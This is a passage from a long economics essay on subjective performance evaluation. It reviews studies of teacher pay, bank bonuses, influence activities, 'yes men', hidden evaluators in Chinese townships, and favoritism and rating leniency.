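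Andrabi and Brown (2019) registered the design of *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers* after the pay cycle had ended and they had looked at midyear grades and lesson videos. They named test scores, attendance and general teaching quality as their main outcomes, listed socio-emotional skills as secondary, and did not mention test preparation. The registered design also has raises of up to 15% rather than 10%. The result on test preparation is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict, which makes it more believable, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had committed to that outcome in advance. Brown (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in her CV, so the figures may change.

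Before the trial, the researchers asked teachers which contract they would prefer. According to *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the formula changed teaching mainly among those who had not chosen performance pay. A school that let teachers choose their contract might therefore see less drill and less yelling than one that imposed the formula on everyone.

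### Separating noise from distortion

Manager ratings may have worked well because they were less noisy or less distorted than test scores. Andrabi and Brown tried to measure how much each difference contributed.

In the models of the first section, noise matters because cautious workers want compensation for risk. In a contest with fixed prizes, it also weakens the incentive itself. The spread of raises is always the same, so the more of it that luck accounts for, the less of it effort can account for. Let $|g|$ be how strongly a teacher's actions affect pay. Then

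$$|g| = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(P) - \sigma^2}{\mathrm{var}(a)}}$$

where $\mathrm{var}(P)$ is the variance of pay, $\sigma^2$ is the part due to luck, and $\mathrm{var}(a)$ is the variance in what teachers do. If the variance of pay is 100, the variance in actions is 1 and luck accounts for 36, the incentive has a strength of 8. If luck accounts for 64, the strength falls to 6. Teachers then put in a quarter less effort, although the ranking rewards the same mix of activities as before.

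Teachers saw the manager's rating as less noisy than test scores. Those paid on the rating were more likely than those paid on test scores to say that hard work brought a bigger raise and that the raise was within their control. The average difference was 0.14 standard deviations.

Andrabi and Brown estimated how noise in managers' ratings affects teaching by comparing schools with accurate and inaccurate managers. They measured accuracy by asking teachers how accurately their manager would rate three colleagues. A manager's poor judgment should weaken the link between effort and pay only in schools where the manager sets the raise. Subtracting the difference in teaching between accurate and inaccurate managers in the other schools from the same difference in these schools should therefore remove the influence of other differences between schools.

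By this method, one standard deviation more noise lowers test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations and cuts the working week by 13 hours. A cut that large is hard to believe for teachers who work about 40 hours. The estimates are fragile because a manager's inaccuracy predicts only a small part of how noisy teachers think their contract is. The method also assumes that a manager whom teachers distrust does no other kind of harm once she controls their pay.

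To test for distortion, Andrabi and Brown used the goals managers had set for teachers in December 2017, before anyone knew which contract a school would get. Some managers stressed test results, while others stressed training, lesson plans or administrative work. They then checked whether these priorities mattered more in schools where the manager's rating affected pay.

Where managers had put more weight on test targets, pay based on their ratings raised test scores more but lowered socio-emotional scores. Where managers had emphasized professional development, it raised test scores without lowering socio-emotional scores. Judgment therefore did not automatically prevent teaching to the test, because a manager who mainly wanted higher test scores could produce much the same distortion as the formula.

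Andrabi and Brown calculate from these estimates that lower noise under manager ratings raised test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, and that less emphasis on tests lowered them by about 0.03. The two effects nearly cancel, which would explain why the schemes raised scores equally. This calculation matches the actual results almost exactly, but the large margin of error on the noise estimate makes the match less convincing. For socio-emotional skills, noise and distortion together explain only about half of the difference.

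### Which managers could do it

On average, teachers thought their managers would misjudge a colleague by 0.8 of a step on the five-step scale. Among the least accurate fifth of managers, the expected error was more than two steps, enough to turn a 7% raise into a 2% raise. In those managers' schools, manager-rated pay had no detectable effect on test scores. Teachers have little reason to work harder for a rating that seems arbitrary, but managers were not assigned at random, so something else about these schools may be partly responsible for the result.

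The typical manager in the trial was well placed to judge teachers. Managers spent about a third of their time supervising staff and observed each teacher 4.7 times a year, compared with 2.5 times in American schools. They also valued much of what the chain valued. When Andrabi and Brown asked them to rate imaginary teachers, they gave growth in test scores about twice the weight of classroom management or attendance. They rated a teacher at the 90th percentile of test-score growth 0.7 standard deviations higher than one in the middle. Managers therefore already considered test results when judging teachers, which helps explain why their ratings raised scores as much as the formula did.

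Managers' actual ratings were lower for teachers who ran unpleasant classrooms, but also for those who spent more time on analysis and inquiry or let pupils talk more. Other differences between teachers could explain these correlations, but they are a reason to doubt that managers were good at recognizing the higher-order teaching that standardized tests miss.

The trial lasted only one pay cycle. Managers had already been rating teachers every December, so the procedure was familiar, but a year may be too short for teachers to learn what pleases a manager when ratings affect pay. Teachers paid by manager ratings were somewhat more likely to think that a colleague who wanted a bigger raise should spend extra time on administrative tasks, which is a slight sign that such learning had begun. Andrabi and Brown found that these tasks had no clear benefit for pupils. Teachers did not report more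 favoritism under manager ratings than under test-score pay, although a separate study by Brown found that managers gave men higher ratings when the ratings affected raises.

The results may not carry over to other schools or jobs, because the pupils came from upper-middle-class and upper-class families and the chain had an established system of supervision. Formulas also do not always have side effects like these. In *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, a randomized trial among agricultural advisers in Punjab, formula pay caused no visible loss of quality.

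### Giving the judge better data

The school trial replaced a formula with judgment. In 2003, a German retail bank moved in the other direction, giving objective data to managers who had been relying on their own impressions. The bank wanted to start measuring individual sales and agreed with its works council, an elected body that represents employees, to test the idea first. Manthei and Sliwka (2018) analyzed the results in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*.

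A branch that met its profit target received a bonus pool, which the branch manager divided among the staff. Managers had no access to sales figures for individual employees. From July, managers in 23 of the bank's more than 250 branches could see how much profit each employee had brought in. The bank told them to set individual targets and divide the pool according to the results.

Profits in those branches rose by about 2% compared with the others. Profits from consumer loans, which made up more than 90% of the total, did not change on average. The gains came from minor products. Profits rose by about 18% on investment products and about 42% on savings plans, although much of the increase in savings plans came during a rush to buy before an expected cut in a government subsidy.

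Manthei and Sliwka explain this pattern by the manager's limited time. In their model, a manager who wants to judge each employee's total contribution watches the most profitable work most closely. She also knows that her impressions are imprecise, so she gives only partial credit for what looks like good or bad performance. The share of any extra effort that reaches her evaluation is

$$\frac{t}{t+k}$$

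where $t$ is the time she spends on that part of the job and $k$ is the variance of the error in one hour's observation divided by the variance of true performance.

Suppose $k$ is 1, success with loans is worth twice as much as success with credit cards, and the manager has four hours per employee. In the model, she spends three hours on loans and one on cards. An employee then gets credit for 75% of extra effort on loans but only 50% on cards. If the team doubles in size and she has two hours per employee, the shares fall to about 63% and 25%. With complete sales figures, both would be 100%. Sales data should therefore help most in large branches and with minor products.

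The results fit this prediction. In the largest fifth of branches, profits rose by more than 5%. In branches with six or fewer employees, profits from investment products rose by 28% but those from loans fell by almost 3%, and total profits hardly changed. Staff in small branches sold every product, so more time on investments left less for loans, whereas staff in larger branches could specialize. Manthei and Sliwka note other possible explanations for the difference between large and small branches. For example, employees in a large team may be more likely to rely on colleagues to fill the bonus pool when nobody can see individual results.

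Managers still set targets and divided the money, while the data covered the work they had no time to watch. This combination of judgment and measurement did better than judgment alone. But no branch set bonuses by formula alone, and the bank told managers to follow the figures, so the experiment can't show how much their judgment added. Manthei and Sliwka also had no records of individual bonuses, so they couldn't use them to check how managers used the data.

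The bank's measure was unusually good because it recorded the profit the bank wanted to increase, but it still led to some gaming. Staff in the 23 branches learned of the change in May and soon arranged about 11% more customer appointments. Profits did not rise significantly until July, when individual measurement began. Manthei and Sliwka conclude that employees lined up customers early and delayed the sales until they would count toward their own results, which improved their figures without benefiting the bank.

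Better data therefore raised output and created a new opportunity for gaming in the same branches. The experiment also didn't measure what happened to customers. If an employee had sold people investments they didn't need, as Sears mechanics sold unnecessary repairs, the extra profit would have counted as an improvement.

### Why car dealers leave room for discretion

Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues surveyed 526 department managers at 250 American car dealerships for *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives* (2004). They found that dealerships use discretionary bonuses to make up for perceived weaknesses in their formulas and to reduce the risk in employees' pay.

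Discretionary bonuses can protect employees against noise in a performance measure, whether or not anyone is gaming it. If a used-car manager misses a sales target because a nearby factory has closed, for example, a discretionary bonus can make up some of the lost pay. The popularity of such bonuses is therefore poor evidence that they prevent gaming.

Dealerships can also address gaming by choosing better measures. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2006) used the same survey and found that dealerships put the most weight on measures that were less open to distortion and manipulation. This held for both formula bonuses and less formal rewards such as promotion and greater autonomy. Even when rewards depend on judgment, an easily manipulated measure is less useful to the person deciding.

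The 2004 survey also linked discretionary bonuses with greater satisfaction with pay, higher productivity and higher profits. The bonuses may not have caused these results, since well-run dealerships may be more willing to trust their managers' discretion. These findings and those of *Incentive Effects of Subjective Allocations of Rewards and Penalties* concern output. Employees in the latter study did better after a reward that the company's objective ranking had not led them to expect, and worse after an unexpected punishment.

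## Influence activities: effort spent on the evaluator

A worker who wants a good rating can spend her time doing her job better or trying to influence the person who rates her. Two papers from 1988 set out the theory of these influence activities.

In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) argues that if a manager has full discretion over decisions such as who wins a promotion or who has to move to another town, the workers affected will waste working time trying to sway her. These decisions matter to workers because changing jobs is costly and contracts usually don't compensate them for what the employer decides after hiring them.

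Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, explain that a manager has to listen to people with a stake in her decision because they are often the only ones who know the facts she needs. A head teacher looking for a new head of mathematics has to ask the mathematics teachers what the job requires, and several of them may want it, which gives them a reason to slant their answers. But she would probably choose worse if she stopped asking, so some of the effort they spend on influencing her is useful to the school.

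### Pleasing the evaluator with work and with favors

De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, take from Milgrom and Roberts a distinction between productive and unproductive influence. Productive influence is real work that a person chooses because the evaluator will see it or cares about it. A junior official in a Chinese township might work hardest on the tasks her evaluator assigned, or join a project he started. Unproductive influence does nothing for the organization. She might flatter him, make his tea or pick up his children from school. (She might also bribe him, but that takes a corrupt evaluator, and the rest can happen with an honest one.)

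Unproductive influence is close to gaming. In productive influence, employees shift effort toward the work the evaluator watches, much as the teacher drops essays to teach the arithmetic that is tested. How much harm this does depends on what the evaluator watches. In Manthei and Sliwka's model, bank managers watch the most profitable products most closely, so employees who focus on those products mostly serve the bank. An evaluator who cares about a pet project draws effort to that project instead.

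### Why a manager can't just ignore it

Milgrom and Roberts concluded in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990) that the obvious remedy, a manager's announcement that she will ignore all attempts at influence, often fails because she can't stick to it. Suppose a firm promises to promote this year's most productive worker. By the end of the year the work is already done, and the firm would rather promote the person whose training and credentials best suit the new job. Workers foresee this, so they spend the year polishing their credentials at the expense of their current work.

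Whereas the firm in Baker and colleagues' model breaks its promise in order to save money, the firm here does so in order to make a better decision, which means that honest and intelligent managers have the problem too.

Milgrom and Roberts count both the lost time and the resulting bad decisions as influence costs. A manager who understands what each person wants can sometimes correct for the slant in what they tell her. Milgrom and Roberts give the US Congress as an example of where this correction is impossible. Congress relies on the military for information about military spending, and it can't tell how much of each request comes from rivalry between the services, personal ambition or real concern for national security.

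### Taking the decision away from the manager

Milgrom concludes that an efficient organization limits its managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the staff and very little to the organization.

Suppose two teachers want the same post, which is worth 10 to each of them, and each believes her chance of getting it equals her share of their total lobbying. Each will put in effort worth 2.5, because beyond that point the extra effort outweighs the gain from a better chance, so together they spend 5. If hearing them out improves the head's choice by an amount worth 2 to the school, a seniority rule or even a coin toss would be better than letting her decide. If the improvement is worth 20, the school should accept the lobbying.

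Milgrom and Roberts describe three alternatives to taking the decision away: an organization can restrict access to the people who decide, change its criteria to favor those who do well in productive work, or pay people directly to use their time as it wants. They find that the organization should use such payments only as a last resort.

Milgrom and Roberts's 1990 chapter in Alt and Shepsle gives two real examples. Some universities make each school live on its own revenue. Professors still complain that another department has higher salaries, but they have less to gain from complaining because money can't easily move between schools. Large Japanese firms involve employees heavily in decisions, and Milgrom and Roberts argue that lifetime employment for key staff, promotion largely by seniority and small pay differences leave those employees with little reason to lobby.

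Their most detailed case is Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent company. Within a year, 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff had left. Houston had paid key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone." Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees in other divisions wanted similar pay. They admit that Tenneco's executives may simply have seen a chance to cut costs, so the case is only suggestive.

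Rules like these also do harm, which Milgrom and Roberts count as a third kind of influence cost. Less qualified people get important jobs, good employees quit because that is the only way to earn more, and managers decide without information they could have had. With performance pay, the rules also make gaming harder to correct. If a head teacher has no say over bonuses, teachers have no reason to flatter her, but she also can't lower the bonus of a teacher who spends a month on practice papers.

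### Telling the boss what she already thinks

Influence activities can also distort the information a supervisor receives. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. This incentive arises from the firm's need to get them to work, even if nobody is vain or insecure.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know a number, such as the best setting for a machine. She has a rough estimate and hires a worker to find a better one. His answer will be more accurate if he works harder, but she can't see his effort and nobody will ever learn the true number. Her only option is to pay him more the closer his answer is to her own estimate.

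This works well if he has no idea what she thinks, because his own finding is then his best guess at her estimate, and a more accurate finding will usually come closer to it. It works less well once he has a hint of what she thinks.

Suppose he finds that the best setting is 100, and the hint suggests that she favors 60. The errors in his finding and in the hint about her estimate each have a variance of 1, the error in her estimate has a variance of 2, and neither of them knows anything else. If he wanted to get the setting right, he would treat the hint as weak evidence about the machine and answer 90. But he is paid for matching her estimate, and the best prediction of it puts a weight of one quarter on his own finding and three quarters on the hint, so he answers 70.

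She can't undo this even if she knows exactly how he arrives at his answer, because she doesn't know what hint he heard. The best estimate she can recover from the 70 has ten times the error variance of his honest finding. If he knew her opinion precisely, he would repeat it and she would learn nothing. He also has a reason to spend time finding out what she thinks instead of testing the machine.

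A flat wage removes the incentive to echo her, but also the incentive to test the machine. Prendergast finds that a firm may still prefer to drop incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weak incentives, this one applies even to a job with one task. Prendergast also expects conformity to lead to more centralized decisions.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the firm has to choose between effort and honesty. They show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get the worker to work hard and be honest. That seems right in theory, but most annual appraisals are much cruder than an optimal contract, so Prendergast's problem may still be common in practice.

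Competition among employees doesn't reliably solve this problem. Fuchs suggested a tournament to stop employers from lying about performance, but Cummins and Nyman (2013) show that a tournament can turn employees into yes men whose investment decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. Individual contracts reduce this conformity in their model.

Workers sometimes have good reasons to agree with the boss. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that a boss's instruction contains information, so a sensible person gives it some weight, as the worker would in moving from 100 to 90. They also describe workers with a bad reason to disagree, who defy the boss to look talented.

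Overcoming Bias raises a more awkward objection. In the model, a boss who wants honest work should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, but real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests this is because most bosses have their own bosses, who will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. It offers no data for this explanation, but the observation about real bosses is hard to dismiss.

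Opinions are hard to keep secret in a small office. It may be easier to hide whose opinion counts, an approach de Janvry and colleagues tested in China.

### Two supervisors and one evaluator

The Chinese government hires more than 30,000 graduates a year to work in rural townships on two-year contracts, as clerks, primary school teachers and clinic nurses. Most of them badly want the permanent post that may follow, and they need a satisfactory evaluation to get it. Each graduate reports to two leaders of the same official rank, one from the Communist Party and one in charge of administration. Both assign her work, but normally only one evaluates her, and she knows from the start which one.

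De Janvry and colleagues worked with two provincial governments to change this for all 3,785 such graduates the provinces employed in 2017. For each graduate, they chose one of her two supervisors at random as the evaluator. In September they told two-thirds of the graduates who their evaluator was, and told the rest that a random draw at the end of the cycle would decide. They never told the supervisors who the evaluator was. The following June they collected ratings from both supervisors and anonymous ratings from up to five colleagues in each graduate's office.

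Influence is hard to study because an outsider can't easily tell flattery from friendliness or ambition from diligence. Choosing the evaluator at random gets around this difficulty. If graduates treated both supervisors alike, the two should give the same ratings on average.

De Janvry and colleagues describe the graduate's choice with a simple model. She divides a fixed amount of time among shared work that both supervisors value, $X$, tasks that only supervisor $j$ assigns or sees, $x_j$, and flattery of supervisor $j$, $u_j$. The organization's benefit, $P$, and supervisor $j$'s rating, $Y_j$, are

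$$P = X + x_1 + x_2, \qquad Y_j = \alpha X + x_j + u_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight supervisors put on shared work. If $s_j$ is the chance that supervisor $j$ turns out to be the evaluator, she chooses her hours to maximize

$$\alpha X + s_1(x_1 + u_1) + s_2(x_2 + u_2)$$

minus the cost of her effort, which rises faster and faster as she does more of any one activity. When she knows the evaluator, his $s$ is 1 and the other supervisor's is 0. When she doesn't, both are one half. Hiding the evaluator therefore halves the return on influencing either supervisor, but it leaves the return on shared work as it was.

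Suppose, for example, that she has nine hours, $\alpha$ is 1, and each activity costs her the square of the hours she spends on it divided by 12. The last hour of an activity then costs her one sixth of the number of hours she spends on it. If she knows the evaluator, an hour of anything he values earns her 1, so she splits her time equally. If she doesn't, an hour of influence earns only one half, so she moves time into shared work until the last hour of each activity is worth the same to her, net of its cost. For the table, we assume she then divides her influence evenly between the two supervisors.

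| | Evaluator known | Evaluator hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of shared work | 3 | 5 |
| Hours on one supervisor's tasks | 3 | 2 |
| Hours of flattery | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to the organization | 6 | 7 |
| Evaluator's rating | 9 | 7 |
| Other supervisor's rating | 3 | 7 |

So the model predicts that if the employee knows which supervisor is the evaluator, he will rate her higher than the other supervisor does. It also predicts that hiding who the evaluator is will improve her work and raise the other supervisor's rating. The evaluator's own rating could rise or fall, because she does more of the work both supervisors value but spends less effort influencing him. In this example his rating falls from 9 to 7, but if supervisors valued the shared work twice as much, it would rise from 16 to 18.

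### The evaluator's higher ratings

De Janvry and colleagues estimated that when employees knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other supervisor did. When the evaluator's identity was hidden, the estimated difference was −0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

The 0.31 estimate counts the gap between evaluators' and other supervisors' ratings twice, because it measures how much the difference between two supervisors' ratings changes when the role of evaluator passes from one to the other. For example, if the evaluator always gave 5.3 and the other supervisor 5.1, the first supervisor's rating minus the second's would go from −0.2 to +0.2 when the first became the evaluator, a change of 0.4. The average gap was therefore closer to 0.16 points. The raw averages also fit the smaller figure, since evaluators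 in the two schemes together gave 5.19 and the other supervisors 5.11. Halving the estimate makes the effect modest but doesn't change its statistical significance.

In administrative records, each additional point from the evaluator was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of a permanent post, while the other supervisor's rating showed no clear association. If the link is causal, a gap of 0.16 points would have raised the average graduate's chance by about one percentage point.

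The gap probably doesn't come from how the evaluators behaved. About a third of the supervisors in the known-evaluator group learned their role before giving their ratings, which might have led them to pay closer attention or feel responsible for the graduate's career. But the gap was almost the same whether or not the supervisors knew. Evaluators also didn't report assigning more tasks than the other supervisors, or being more familiar with the graduate's work.

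The graduates' answers point to productive influence. When a graduate knew that a supervisor was her evaluator, his share of the tasks she listed was 3 percentage points higher, and she was 7 points more likely to name one of his tasks as her most important. She also reported improving more in the areas he cared about. De Janvry and colleagues found none of these patterns when they hid the evaluator's identity. These self-reported differences are small, but all are in the direction the theory predicts.

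### What hiding the evaluator changed

The table shows the effect of hiding the evaluator's identity and the average for all graduates. The effects on the evaluator's rating and on permanent posts could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding the evaluator | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 5.23 |
| Colleagues ranking her in the top 10% | +7.7 percentage points | 71% |
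| Colleagues recommending a permanent post | +3.5 percentage points | 87% |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.05 | 5.19 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 5.11 |
| Monthly pay (yuan) | +49 | 2,104 |
| Graduates who got a permanent post | +1.4 percentage points | 45% |

De Janvry et al. rely mainly on coworkers' ratings, because these jobs have few objective measures. The improvement is about as large as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The coworkers saw the work up close, mostly had permanent posts already, and weren't competing with the graduates. The graduates knew that only the evaluator's opinion would count, so they had little reason to court anyone else in the office.

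Colleagues' ratings are still opinions, and these were generous. On average, 71% of the colleagues thought the graduate they were rating belonged in the top 10% of the organization. Equal generosity toward both groups wouldn't create a difference between them, but it would make a real difference harder to detect.

A more serious worry is that co-workers may have marked down flattery itself, even where the work was just as good. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2022) report in *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance*, a shorter account of the trial, that co-workers had some idea that flattery was going on. Asked to guess which supervisor would be more positive about a graduate who knew which one was evaluating her, 57% picked the evaluator. People who notice a co-worker flattering the boss may well give her a lower score out of annoyance.

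Pay provides a check on this. Basic salaries are the same for graduates with the same job, county and starting year, so any difference comes from bonuses, which mostly reward things like overtime and attendance. Graduates with a hidden evaluator earned 2.3% more. Among the 193 nurses the difference was about 6%, equivalent to nearly six extra night shifts a month, but that estimate is imprecise because there were so few nurses. Some workplaces also use their own criteria to award bonuses, and the two supervisors run those workplaces, so pay isn't entirely independent of their opinions.

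De Janvry and colleagues also checked other explanations for the improvement. Graduates who didn't know their evaluator might have flattered both supervisors, but that wouldn't account for the higher bonuses. Graduates who knew they had drawn a hostile evaluator might have given up, which would lower the results of the group that knew. Before the draw, the researchers had asked each graduate which supervisor she preferred. Hiding the evaluator had a similar benefit when they compared the graduates who didn't know their evaluator only with those who had drawn their favorite.

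### How much of it was flattery

The trial did not measure flattery directly. When de Janvry and colleagues asked graduates to name the hardest part of the job, 15% chose handling their relationship with their supervisors. Hiding the evaluator's identity lowered this share by 3 percentage points but did not change the share who chose relationships with colleagues. It also made graduates slightly more likely to say that hard work pays off. These answers are consistent with flattery, but a graduate might also find the relationship stressful because one person controls her future, whether or not she flatters that person.

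When graduates knew who would evaluate them, evaluators rated those from their own county 0.19 points higher than others. This advantage disappeared when the graduates didn't know. An evaluator's fondness for people from home should be the same in both groups, so de Janvry and colleagues conclude that the graduates were doing something to earn the higher ratings. They can't tell whether it was favors or extra work on the evaluator's tasks.

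In the model, an hour on the evaluator's tasks is worth as much to the organization as an hour of shared work, and total hours are fixed. Moving time from one to the other therefore adds nothing, so the whole gain from hiding who the evaluator is comes from less flattery. In the worked example, the benefit rises from 6 to 7 because flattery falls from three hours to two.

The trial's best evidence on behavior, however, concerns productive influence. Flattery may have been more common than the survey could detect. Shared work may also be worth more than the model assumes, or graduates may have worked longer hours when they couldn't rely on one supervisor, as the nurses' night shifts suggest. Or colleagues may mainly notice shared work, so the ratings they gave could have risen while the organization as a whole gained less.

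### Missing graduates and missing comparisons

De Janvry and colleagues lost 929 of the 3,785 graduates, or 24.5%, before the final survey. Most had moved to another post or had a supervisor who moved, and others left for graduate school or a regular civil service job. The losses were similar in both groups, and the same kinds of people left each. When the researchers recalculated the results with a method that allows for uneven losses, little changed except that the pay estimates became less precise.

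The comparison between supervisors is missing more data. It needs ratings from both supervisors, and de Janvry and colleagues had both for only about half of the original graduates. Missing ratings were no more common in one group than the other, so bias seems unlikely, but the result describes only graduates who stayed in their posts and whose two supervisors both answered a survey.

An organization can copy the scheme only if it has at least two people who could judge the same worker about equally well. De Janvry and colleagues point out that if the organization knows one supervisor is clearly the better judge, openly naming him as the evaluator may work just as well. Their trial lasted nine months, which gave graduates little time to find new ways of pleasing two people.

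The trial can't show whether a formula would have done better, because a supervisor's opinion decided the evaluation in both groups. A formula would have been hard to write for most of these jobs. Even the teachers among the graduates often taught art, music or the youngest children, who take no school-wide exams. Hiding the evaluator made influence less rewarding but didn't eliminate it. In the worked example, the graduate still spends four of her nine hours on it. The total loss from influence under subjective evaluation is therefore probably larger than the difference between the two groups.

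## Favoritism, leniency and compressed ratings

A rating can be wrong even when nobody tries to influence the evaluator. A head teacher may like one teacher more than another, dislike giving bad news, or have seen too little to tell good work from average work. Favoritism means rewarding people because the evaluator likes them or has ties to them, rather than for their performance. Leniency means ratings are too high on average. Compression means ratings differ less than the work does.

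Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, cite surveys, laboratory experiments and company records that document leniency and compression. The two together can produce what they call a Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average.

### What each error does to incentives

Suppose a school pays its teachers $20 for each point of a rating that runs from 0 to 100. Ana's work deserves a 50, Beth's a 60 and Carol's a 70. If the ratings are accurate, each of them can earn another $100 by improving her work by five points.

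| Ratings | Ana | Beth | Carol | Beth's gain from improving by five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 60 | 70 | $100 |
| Lenient (15 points added) | 65 | 75 | 85 | $100 |
| Very lenient (40 points added) | 90 | 100 | 100 | $0 |
| Compressed (halfway to 60) | 55 | 60 | 65 | $50 |
| Favoritism (25 points added for Ana) | 75 | 60 | 70 | $100 |

Mild leniency costs the school $300 per teacher but doesn't change the reward for better work. If the school expects this, it can offer a lower base salary. But Beth and Carol have nothing to gain by improving once their ratings reach the top of the scale.

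Compression directly weakens incentives, here by half. The school could offset this by paying $40 a point, but that has a side effect if the head also has favorites.

Favoritism doesn't change Beth's reward for better work, because Ana gets her 25 points whatever anyone does. But if the school promotes the teacher with the highest rating, it promotes Ana, the weakest of the three. If it gives a prize for the highest rating, Ana can let her work slip by almost five points and still win, while Carol has to improve by more than five to get a prize she already deserves. A teacher who doesn't yet know whether the head will like her will also want extra pay for taking that risk.

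### Money on the line

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who cares about her subordinate's pay as well as her own. She values each dollar the worker receives at $\eta$ dollars of her own. This number is positive for someone she likes and negative for someone she dislikes, and nobody knows it until the two have met. The firm has some information of its own about the worker's performance, and it cuts the supervisor's pay by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda$ times the square of the gap between her rating and that information. If each rating point adds $\tau$ to the worker's pay, she shades the rating by

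$$b = \frac{\eta\,\tau}{\lambda}$$

Suppose she values a dollar paid to a friend at 20 cents, a rating point is worth $20, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. She then adds 10 points to the friend's rating, which gives the friend an extra $200. If the school doubles the pay per point to make up for compressed ratings, she adds 20 points, and the friend gets an extra $800.

Favoritism differs from ordinary noise, such as a flu outbreak that lowers test scores, because a supervisor's bias grows with the money that depends on her rating. Prendergast and Topel conclude that where favoritism does harm, the firm should give the rating less weight than its accuracy seems to justify.

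A simplified example shows why. A school divides a fixed amount of incentive between the head's rating of a teacher and a measure of its own. The error in the head's view of the teacher has a variance of 1, and the error in the school's measure has a variance of 3. If the head had no favorites, the school would expose teachers to the least luck by putting 75% of the weight on her rating. Now suppose favoritism adds variance to the rating equal to four times the square of the rating's weight. The best weight falls to 50%, at which point favoritism adds a variance of 1. The school should not raise the weight to the 60% that fixed error variances of 2 and 3 would justify, because the head would then shade her ratings more and increase their error.

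In the model, a firm whose workers don't mind risk should not base pay on ratings at all and should use them only to decide who does which job. Prendergast and Topel note that this matches a traditional rule of thumb among managers, to keep appraisals separate from merit pay.

The same reasoning may explain why firms rely on crude facts such as seniority, which a supervisor can't distort. Prendergast and Topel cite a finding that only 14% of nonunion firms based layoffs on productivity alone. They also describe an economics department that gives tenure to anyone with six articles in refereed journals, including one in a top-five journal, and gives little weight to senior colleagues' opinions of the research. In an earlier version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel (1993) suggest that firms may also tie wages to jobs as a credible way to reward the best performers.

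Part of Prendergast and Topel's analysis weakens the case for giving supervisors' ratings little weight in pay. Supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay, and the firm can benefit from this, for example by paying supervisors less. If the firm could set the penalty for bias at exactly the right level, favoritism would give it no reason to weaken incentives and might even lead it to strengthen them. A low weight makes sense again if something prevents this, such as supervisors' own dislike of risk. Few firms can set the penalty so exactly, so the advice to reduce the weight seems more useful in practice. Prendergast and Topel also mention a 1979 survey of grievance procedures in which almost half of 128 firms had never overturned a supervisor's decision. They take this as a possible sign that firms give supervisors too much authority, though it may also mean that supervisors were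 usually right.

In the model, if everyone knows that a supervisor marks women down by five points, the firm can add the five points back. The lasting damage comes from uncertainty about whether a particular supervisor is prejudiced. If that uncertainty is greater for women than for men, and favoritism does harm, the firm should rely more on objective measures when it pays women. Prendergast and Topel cite evidence that women do work in occupations that make more use of such measures.

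### Generosity between strangers

In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) tested a version of this model online with 780 people. Some typed out text from hard-to-read images. Others, acting as supervisors, saw a random sample of a worker's results and estimated the percentage entered correctly. Kusterer and Sliwka varied whether the rating set the worker's bonus, whether the supervisor earned money for accuracy, and how large a sample the supervisor saw.

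In a laboratory experiment, supervisors who had seen the same results gave higher ratings when the worker's bonus depended on the rating, even though supervisor and worker were anonymous and would never deal with each other again. These ratings also tended to be less informative about who had done well. Paying supervisors for accuracy reduced the leniency. The effect of money also appears outside the laboratory. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a 1997 meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams, which found that ratings used for raises or promotions were more lenient than ratings used for research or feedback.

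Supervisors who saw a larger sample gave ratings that varied more with the results. This fits Manthei and Sliwka's account of the German bank, where managers with imprecise impressions gave only partial credit for what they saw. Some compression is therefore an honest response to limited evidence, and telling supervisors to be frank won't remove it.

Prendergast and Topel describe a less innocent cause. A supervisor who expects the firm to compare her rating with its own information will try to guess that information, so she plays down any strong opinion of her own. (MacLeod's explanation, that punishing workers is wasteful, would lead to compression even without such checks.)

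Kusterer and Sliwka expected supervisors who were generous with money in a separate task to inflate ratings most when a bonus was at stake, but found no evidence of it. The generous supervisors spent longer on the rating task and gave more accurate ratings. Concern for workers in general may make someone a more careful judge. The experiment didn't test whether the same holds for concern about a particular friend, because no supervisor rated a friend.

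### Friends on a fruit farm

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, studied real social ties at a large British fruit farm, which hired students from eight Eastern European countries for the 2003 season. Pickers earned a piece rate, and each manager supervised about 20 of them. Managers decided who got the rows with the most fruit and whose full crates to replace first, though they didn't rate anyone. A picker who waits five minutes in every hour for an empty crate loses about 8% of her output, so a manager's help could raise her pay.

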